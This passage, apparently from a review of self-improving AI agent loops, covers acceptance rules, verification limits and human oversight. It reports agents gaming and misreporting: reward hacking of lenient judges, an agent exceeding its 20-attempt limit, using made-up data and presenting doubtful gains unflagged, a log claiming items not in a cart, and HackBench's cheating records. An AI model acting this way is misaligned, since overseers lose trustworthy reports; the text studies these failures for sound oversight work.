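| Limit running time and the number of candidates | Yes | The rule can run every candidate up to the limit |

A rule can avoid the theorem and still be bad. People can misjudge an agent, and a rule that rejects every rewrite stops all progress. If the Gödel machine's axioms are true, it never accepts a bad rewrite, but Moser and colleagues show that any rule of this type misses infinitely many real improvements.

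### What a time limit cannot see

The last row of the table describes practical loops, which test a finite number of candidates and stop any run that exceeds a time limit. Testing all the candidates takes longer than the limit for a single run, so a candidate that tried to simulate the whole procedure would run out of time and fail. The rule can therefore be exactly right about which candidates score higher within the limit.

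The self-reference theorem therefore doesn't prevent the loops in earlier sections from working. It also doesn't explain their failures, since faulty labels and lenient judges were enough to cause reward hacking. A meta-agent that learns what a judge scores highly resembles the candidate in the proof, but it only needs to exploit a weakness in one judge.

A time limit creates a different problem, because the score within the limit may not be the score that matters. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the two move in opposite directions. With ten tasks, it goes like this:

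| Updates accepted | Correct within the limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update speeds up one task and breaks another. The rule registers the gain but not the loss, because the broken task was already too slow to count. This example shows that such a decline is possible, not that it is common. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss here if the slow answers could finish within it.

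### An error budget that has to last forever

A finite loop can also divide an error budget among its tests, as the Statistical Gödel Machine does. If the loop never stops, each test's share of the budget keeps shrinking, and both good and bad candidates become less likely to pass. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, proves that under certain conditions the expected number of good changes such a loop ever accepts is finite. Scrivens writes about safe and unsafe changes, but the mathematics also applies to helpful and unhelpful ones.

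Suppose test scores follow bell curves, and good candidates score on average one standard deviation higher than bad ones. If the loop divides a 5% budget as in the previous section's example, Scrivens's formula caps a good candidate's chance of passing at 17% on the first test, 1% on the tenth and 0.03% on the hundredth.

The result requires that the scores of good and bad candidates overlap, that the evidence doesn't keep getting better, and that the shares shrink about as fast as 1/*n*ᵖ for some *p* above 1, or faster. It doesn't apply to some budgets with more slowly shrinking shares, but Scrivens gives a separate limit for any finite run. With one million tests and a budget of one expected false acceptance, a rule could accept at most about 87 of a million good candidates.

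That figure assumes a gap of one standard deviation. With a gap of three, the same formula gives about 40,000. The shop can widen the gap by running more cases per candidate, so the theorem is mainly a reason not to use the same amount of evidence forever. Scrivens's solution is to prove changes safe using a bound on how quickly a model's behaviour can vary with its weights. That could work for small weight changes, but there is no obvious equivalent bound for a rewritten prompt or tool.

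### How much could the loop have written?

The amount of evidence a loop needs also depends on how many different agents it could produce. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) measures this by *capacity*, or VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases for which a set of models can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers.

Suppose a shop's refund rules each approve any order below a cut-off price. For a single order, the shop can get either answer by moving the cut-off. But no cut-off will refuse a $20 order and approve an $80 one, so the capacity of this set of rules is 1.

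Wang and colleagues use polynomials as a richer example. Suppose a rule approves an order whenever a polynomial of its price is positive. A polynomial of degree *d* can change sign up to *d* times, so such rules have a capacity of *d* + 1. A loop that raises the degree whenever this improves the fit could reach degree 49. Its rule could then match any 50 verdicts, even random ones, on orders with different prices, so a perfect score would be no evidence that the rule will judge the next order correctly.

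Wang and colleagues consider a guarantee that, for any data distribution, a number of cases fixed in advance is enough for the system to come close to the best model in its set with high probability. They prove that this guarantee still holds under self-modification if and only if all the models the system could reach, taken together, have bounded capacity. Limiting each version's capacity separately isn't enough. A single fixed refund rule has a capacity of zero, because it can give only one pattern of answers, but the set of all possible refund rules has unlimited capacity.

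A loop with a finite set of candidates always meets this condition. It takes 2ᵈ different models to produce every pattern on *d* cases, so 1,000 fixed rules have a capacity of at most 9. But bounded capacity can still be far too large to be useful. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives the number of cases sufficient to measure every prompt's pass rate to within 5 points, with 95% confidence:

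| Prompts that the guarantee covers | Cases |
|---|---|
| One prompt, chosen before anyone draws the cases | About 740 |
| 1,000 prompts, written before anyone draws the cases | About 2,100 |
| Every possible prompt of 10,000 characters, using 100 different characters | About 9.2 million |

The figure in the third row is so large because it covers every prompt the meta-agent could write after reading the cases, including one that contains their answers. No shop could pay for a test that large, but it can afford a final test on fresh cases. The figure for that test, in the first row, stays the same however many prompts the loop could have written.

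Wang and colleagues also propose an acceptance rule. A new version must beat the old one on validation data by more than the measurement error, and it must belong to a set of limited capacity that the developers fixed before seeing those data. The loop can then reuse the data, because the error bound holds for every version in the set at once. REUSE hides the evaluation scores, so it needs no such limit on what the meta-agent may write. Wang and colleagues' guarantee fails if the agent can loosen the acceptance rule.

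The theorem doesn't mean that a loop without a capacity limit will get worse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do much better than worst-case bounds suggest. Their proof that self-modification can destroy learnability also uses an agent that is explicitly rewarded for increasing its capacity. For a loop that rewrites prompts, the theorem is a reason not to trust a score on reused cases, but it is little help in predicting how the agent will do on real requests.

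### Weighing repairs against damage

A shop only needs to know whether this prompt is better for its own customers, so its rule doesn't have to be right about every program or every data distribution. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for improvement that separates tasks the agent was failing from tasks it already handled.

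Let *Z* be the agent's failure rate and *L* the contribution that better results on failed tasks make to the overall score. Let δ be a limit on the average change, up or down, on tasks that previously succeeded. The new harness is better overall if

*L* > (1 − *Z*) × δ

Suppose the refund agent fails 40% of requests and a new prompt raises the pass rate on those by 15 points. This adds 0.4 × 15 = 6 points to the overall pass rate. If pass rates on the other 60% change by 5 points on average, they can lower the overall rate by at most 0.6 × 5 = 3 points, so the prompt gains at least 3 points. If they change by 10 points on average, the possible loss is 6 points and the condition no longer guarantees a gain.

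The shop can only estimate these quantities, so Cai and colleagues' acceptance rule requires the gain to exceed the possible loss even after allowing for sampling error. Under their assumptions, this limits the chance of a false acceptance in each round, and the guaranteed gains add up over rounds. The shop must collect new reference data after each acceptance.

The rule becomes too cautious as the agent improves. With δ set at 5 points and 3 points of total estimation error, an agent that passes about 92% of its cases has too few failures left to outweigh the possible damage, so the rule rejects every candidate, even a harmless one. Another version from Cai and colleagues subtracts only measured losses and an allowance for error, so it can accept some improvements beyond that point. Smaller improvements still need more evidence. In the worst case, halving the distance to a perfect score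 at least doubles the lower bound on the number of test runs.

The researchers also tested how often a cautious rule misses useful changes. They used three methods to generate 288 candidate changes to an agent's harness on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming. In later tests on separate tasks, about a third of the candidates appeared to meet a target for gains on failed tasks and limited changes elsewhere. The acceptance rule, using 48 validation tasks, had approved only two candidates.

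Many of the others may not have been real improvements. The target required a contribution of at least 5 points from failed tasks but allowed an average change of 50 points on the rest. Under Cai and colleagues' own condition, meeting the target guarantees a better agent only if the original failed more than 90% of its tasks. The estimates were also noisy, with three runs per task.

The evidence is stronger for one rejected candidate, which gained at least 5.6 points overall on the 56 audit tasks in further runs, with 95% confidence. The original validation estimated that failed tasks contributed 14.6 points, but the lower confidence bound was 3.8, below the required 5. A rule that used more validation tasks might have accepted the candidate.

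## Where does the loop still depend on people?

An acceptance rule needs a goal, a definition of a good answer and a set of labelled cases before it can compare two agents. People usually supply all three. They also look into suspicious results and decide whether customers get the new agent. For the refund shop, the work looks like this:

| Human work | Example | Main limit on handing it to an agent |
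|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Deciding whether to aim for happier customers or a smaller refund bill | Authority, because the owners bear the consequences |
| Saying what counts as good | Deciding whether the agent may offer store credit before a refund | Knowledge, because staff may never have written the standard down |
| Supplying trusted labels | Marking the correct outcome of 200 past requests | Time for ordinary requests, knowledge for disputed ones |
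| Checking surprising gains | Finding out why the pass rate jumped from 60% to 95% overnight | Knowledge of what could have gone wrong, and time to read traces |
| Approving release | Letting the new agent pay out real money | Authority, because somebody has to answer for its mistakes |

What could remove a limit depends on why people are needed. Better agents can save people time, for example by drafting labels. People can pass on knowledge by writing it down, if they know what to write. But only the owners can give an agent authority over the shop's money, however capable it is, and they remain responsible for the result.

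### How much direction does an agent need?

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested how much an agent gains when people tell it what to measure. The agent built a benchmark of ten tasks for AI research agents and had ten rounds to improve it. In each round, other language models attempted the tasks, and an AI reviewer judged the benchmark on five criteria, such as whether the tasks were possible. The agent then revised the hardest version so far that had met all five criteria, so a low score for the models attempting the tasks counted as success.

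In one run, the agent got no direction and chose its own subject. In others, a person either wrote one sentence about what to measure or wrote a detailed specification and selected the sources. The agent built two benchmarks in these directed runs. In Rebuttal Bench, the question is whether an author's reply resolves a peer reviewer's criticism. Graveyard Bench requires a research idea and checks whether earlier studies have ruled it out.

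Neither of the models in this table took part in the loop, and lower scores mean harder benchmarks:

| Benchmark and human direction | Nemotron, a small open model | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own subject, no direction | 80 | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench, one sentence | 81 | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench, specification and sources | 39.1 | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench, one sentence | 75.4 | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench, specification and sources | 52 | 84.4 |

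The detailed direction made a large difference on Rebuttal Bench, but on Graveyard Bench it lowered Claude Opus 5's score by only about six points. This means much of the added difficulty on Graveyard Bench affected only weaker models. The experiment can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the sources, because people always supplied them together. The run without direction is a weak baseline because it was a single run on a different subject.

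A harder benchmark isn't always better. The AI reviewer ran on the same model as the agent that built the benchmarks, though it did catch some serious faults. One draft had its answers in files that the test-takers could read. Another cited a chapter of a statistics book, but the saved file was a university home page.

Li and colleagues also tried helping an agent in the middle of a run. It was building a third benchmark, about bugs that make a model train badly without causing an error message. A detailed specification had not been enough, and after five rounds the agent's own model still scored above 92. The researchers then split the run in two. One copy continued alone, and the other received three instructions:

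- Give the test-taker a job that lasts several hours.
- Build each task from complete source files instead of excerpts.
- Grade a repair by testing the program's behaviour against the original bug, not with a fixed checker.

The agent's own model scored 64.2 on the final benchmark made with these instructions, compared with 88.1 on the one made without them. Nemotron scored 48.8 instead of 83.8. There was only one run of each kind, but both started from the same draft, so this comparison is fairer than the one with the undirected run.

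None of the three instructions changed what the benchmark measured. An experienced benchmark builder could give this kind of advice on many projects, so a developer could add the instructions to the agent's prompt for next time. Choosing a subject worth measuring is harder to turn into instructions, and Li and colleagues write that they don't yet know how to delegate it.

### Standards that change during grading

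People can only write a detailed specification if they know what they want. In 2024, Shankar and colleagues described a problem they called *criteria drift*, in which people revised their standards while grading a model's outputs. Graders need criteria to judge the outputs, but they often discover their criteria by reading the outputs.

The refund shop's manager might grade 100 replies and at first pass every one that reaches the right outcome. In reply 60, the agent pays the refund but scolds the customer for ordering the wrong size. The manager decides that such replies should fail, but she has already passed two similar ones. A loop that learns from these labels will sometimes reward the behaviour she now rejects.

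There is little later evidence about criteria drift. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues came across it in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a paper on how people check an agent that operates a web browser. Their first study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The participants' ideas of a correct result often changed as the agent worked, and some changed the task after seeing its answer. One noticed an error in a list of recipes and decided it was acceptable. The researchers had to adjust their scoring to follow these changes. They didn't measure how often standards changed, or how many labels in a test set would change as a result.

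The shop could check whether the manager's standard has changed by mixing 20 replies she has already graded into a later batch, without telling her which they are. If she fails five that she previously passed and passes none that she previously failed, her standard has probably become stricter, and she should grade the older replies again. If her verdicts change in both directions, the cases may be ambiguous or she may be grading carelessly.

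Labels can also be wrong when the standard stays the same, as with Wahi's mislabelled contract and some of EDGEGEN's generated cases, so somebody has to check them. Li and colleagues reduced this work when they built HackBench, a second benchmark, made up of long records of research agents cheating. A model inserted cheating into 128 honest records, two other models checked the results, and people settled only the cases where the two disagreed. This focuses human time on the doubtful labels but misses any label that both models get wrong, so a developer who copies the method should also have a person check a random sample of the labels the models agreed on.

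### Eleven improvements in eleven attempts

*Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (Suwannik, 2026) describes a loop that produced results faster than anyone checked them. A chatbot with web search found recent papers with public code and data. Claude Code then reproduced each paper's result and tried to beat it. Claude Code reported success in all eleven experiments, each within a working day. One program for combinatorial optimization became 193 times faster.

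The instructions made success likely. They let the agent choose one measure and one dataset with clear potential for improvement, allowed it up to 20 attempts and told it to stop as soon as it beat the published figure. A marginal or lucky gain would therefore count. In one experiment, the agent had not beaten the published figure after 20 attempts, so it ignored the limit and continued to 38 attempts.

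A person chose the field for each experiment and sometimes corrected its direction. When an early test used a dataset too small to be reliable, Suwannik had the agent switch to another. In other cases, the agent misidentified data files or used made-up data, and produced plausible-looking results without flagging anything that needed checking. Ambiguous instructions also led the agent to pursue the wrong target in at least two experiments, for example when a paper's own method did worse than an older method in the same table.

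One result shows why checking an agent's work requires knowledge of the field. The agent reported that it had more than doubled the success rate of a network defence. But the original paper used a private simulator, so the agent wrote a simplified substitute. The reported gain comes from comparing results on 50 networks in the substitute with results on 200 in the original simulator, and differences between the two tests could account for some or all of it.

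Suwannik accepted the reported gains without auditing the code line by line or running it outside Claude Code. Nobody searched the literature to see whether the improvements were new. The experiments are therefore useful evidence of the mistakes people catch in this kind of work, but they only weakly support the claim that all eleven programs improved.

Another agent could do some of the checking. HackBench tests this by asking a model to read a record and name the commands that cheated. A typical record has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is cheating. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, averaging about 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed cheating and false accusations. Every record contains cheating, so the score doesn't show how often a model would accuse an agent that had done nothing wrong.

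### When live users decide the score

A company with many customers can measure what they do instead of asking a judge to predict it. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns some users to the new version and others to the old one, then compares their behaviour. Because the assignment is random, the two groups differ at the start only by chance. Each test also provides new evidence, which makes it harder for a loop to overfit to old cases.

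*AgentX* (2026) describes a system that improves recommendations at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, and scores its changes with A/B tests. In a side study, its agents built 180 new recommendation models and ran them on public datasets, where 104 beat a simplified copy of the company's model. The system sent 22 of them to live tests. Five produced a gain, and two of those passed the launch review. A good offline score was therefore a poor guide to how real users would respond, although the simplified copy also made the offline test easier to pass.

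The main system divides the work among four parts:

- The **Brainstorm Agent** turns a goal, such as longer viewing time, into proposals based on past experiments, data and research papers.
- The **Developing Agent** writes the code for approved proposals and tests it.
- The **Evaluation Agent** assigns users to the A/B test, reads the results and recommends keeping, extending or discarding the change.
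- The **Harness Evolution** layer studies traces and rewrites the other agents' instructions.

Staff approve, revise, defer or reject proposals before any coding starts. They also review changes that improve the main measure but worsen another that the company wants to protect, such as user retention.

Three copies of the system ran for three weeks and produced 374 ideas. Of these, 106 passed the checks and human review, 100 reached live tests and 10 qualified for full release. Eight of the ten were for the main video feed and raised the time users spent in the app by a total of 0.561%. The other two were for local services and added more than 100 million yuan in annualized revenue.

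Each copy of the system produced 3.7 times as much extra viewing time per week as an engineer, mainly because it ran about 12 experiments at once, compared with 1.5 for an engineer. But an engineer's idea was about twice as likely as one of the system's to reach full release.

A useless change can still pass a live test by luck. If all 100 changes had been useless, a standard 5% test would have made two or three of them look beneficial. AgentX also requires a minimum gain and checks the protected measures, which should reduce that number, but a few of the ten could still be false acceptances.

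Live users also score only the recommendations. When the Harness Evolution layer rewrites an agent's instructions, acceptance depends on replaying old tasks and having an AI evaluator compare the results. Over five rounds, this raised the Brainstorm Agent's score from 75% to 98%. The old and new Brainstorm Agents never competed in a live test, so the increase doesn't show that the new one has better ideas. Over the three weeks, simultaneous experiments rose from 15 to 60 and releasable changes per week rose from two to five, so the system was finding more improvements, but apparently fewer per experiment.

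### Five strategies in eight days

A second system at Kuaishou depends even less on staff. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop for product recommendations. One agent breaks reports of old experiments into reusable lessons. A generator uses these to write a new strategy, and five judging agents rate it for correctness, evidence, completeness, feasibility and novelty. After each A/B test, the system compares the result with earlier ones, saves the lessons and chooses what to try next. The model, prompts and tuning rules never change, so the loop improves only by adding to its memory.

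Staff can block a strategy that threatens the wider system, but they don't edit strategies or judge how much good they will do. The system tested five strategies, each on 10% of live traffic with a control group of the same size. The table compares the last of these with the final strategy from human experts:

| | Human experts | A/B Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 10 rounds in 14 days | 5 rounds in 8 days |
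| Value of goods sold | +2.68% (−0.22 to 5.58) | +4.83% (2.38 to 7.27) |
| Number of orders | +2.25% (0.65 to 3.85) | +1.05% (−0.43 to 2.54) |
| Viewing time | −0.09% (−0.26 to 0.07) | +0.08% (−0.08 to 0.23) |

The agent was faster, but these results don't show that its strategy was better. If the ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals from independent tests, the interval for the difference in sales value is about −1.6 to +5.9 percentage points. The experts' strategy also brought in more additional orders. Jiang and colleagues emphasize that all four protected measures rose under the agent's strategy, but the interval for each measure includes zero, so the tests don't rule out small losses.

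An offline judge was more useful here than in the AgentX side study. An outside model scored strategies that had also been tested live. When one strategy had raised the main measure and another had lowered it, the model scored the first higher in 87% of pairs. A judge like this could save live traffic by rejecting weak strategies early, but users would still decide among the rest.

The system compares tests with a formula that adds up the gains on the main measures and subtracts a penalty for losses on the protected ones. The formula's weights determine how much viewing time the company would give up for higher sales. Test data cannot set these weights because they depend on what the company wants.

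The agent's last strategy took two days to test, which is long enough to count purchases but not to find out how many customers will return the goods or stop using the app next month. Viewing time can also mislead, since people may watch a video to the end and regret it.

An early AgentX experiment promoted videos that people share, save or replay. Viewing time rose by 0.021%, too small a change to be reliable, while the number of active devices fell by 0.023%. The team suspected that low-quality or misleading videos were also attracting shares. The next version counted only stronger signs of interest and weighted them according to how active each user was. Viewing time then rose by 0.071%.

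Extra measures can reveal a harm like this only if someone thinks to include them and the harm appears before the test ends. To detect slower effects, a company could keep a small random group of users on the old version for several months.

### How much can people review?

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) examines 50 published designs for loops that run coding agents. Of these, 36% ask for human approval, mostly before the agent deletes something, spends money, changes a live system or contacts the outside world. Only one loop relies mainly on a person to check the work, while 70% rely on program tests or fixed rules. These figures come from one author's reading of one public catalogue. They cover how the loops were designed and don't measure how carefully people review the results.

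Macedo argues that review becomes more of a bottleneck as agents produce more, but doesn't measure the effect. If the refund shop's loop proposes 20 changes a day and the manager needs 15 minutes to review each, she spends five hours a day reviewing. At 40 changes a day she would need ten hours, so she would have to let the queue grow or spend less time on each change. If automatic tests reject four-fifths of the 40 before she sees them, she needs only two hours.

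Macedo suggests tracking the cost per accepted change, which is total spending divided by the number of changes that survive the checks. The shop should include the manager's time in that total. Suppose each proposal costs $2 to produce and test, and $10 of her time to review. If she reviews all 40 and accepts four, each accepted change costs $120. Only $20 of that is for computing, so a cheaper model would do little to reduce the cost.

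Human attention isn't always the scarcest resource. Of the 268 ideas that failed AgentX's checks, 65% failed because another experiment was already using the same setting, and faster reviewers would not have helped with those. The system's developers recommend checking for conflicts before the Brainstorm Agent starts.

### Should experts review the work or design the tests?

People often miss errors even when they have time to look. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The participants and the agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In another task, the agent recorded in its log that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two.

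The researchers then designed a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy barely changed, differing by 0.18 standard deviations. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the old interface that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

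These studies were small and covered everyday web tasks, but a person who approves a change to an agent's harness also reads a trace and a plausible explanation, and could easily make the same mistake.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, expect people to get worse at overseeing agents the longer they do it. They draw on research showing that people pay less attention after many approval requests and tend to accept automated suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong. People also lose skills they stop using. If the refund agent handles every request for a year, the staff who review it may no longer remember the awkward cases. Much of this evidence comes from other kinds of automation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, giving them practice in the underlying work and adding deliberate pauses before important decisions.

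In *ProofAgent Harness*, Bousetouane (2026) proposes moving experts to an earlier stage, where they would choose the risks to test, set the scoring rules and add difficult cases from their field. Agents would then run the tests and score the results without an expert reading each one. This makes good use of experts' scarce time, because an hour spent improving a scoring rule affects every later test, while an hour reading one trace may affect only one decision. However, the experiments compare models for running the tests, not different uses of experts' time, and Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which has an interest in automated testing.

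Criteria drift is the main difficulty with this plan, because experts write the rules before seeing the outputs that would change their minds. The stalled run in *Aligning Autoresearch* also suggests that rules written in advance aren't enough, since the agent began with a detailed specification and still needed help after five rounds. The experts who design the tests therefore also have to read some of the results.

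The refund shop's manager could write the scoring rules and then read 20 traces a week. Ten could come from runs that look suspicious, such as those on which two judges disagree, and ten could be picked at random to find problems nobody suspected. If she changes her mind about a rule after reading a trace, she would correct the rule and have the program rescore the saved runs. Nobody has compared this arrangement with having a person review every change.

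The manager would still approve each release, and the shop can test how well she catches bad changes. A colleague could slip ten changes known to be harmful into her queue over a few months. If she approves four of them, her approval is a much weaker safeguard than the shop assumed, and the shop should fix the review before speeding up the loop.
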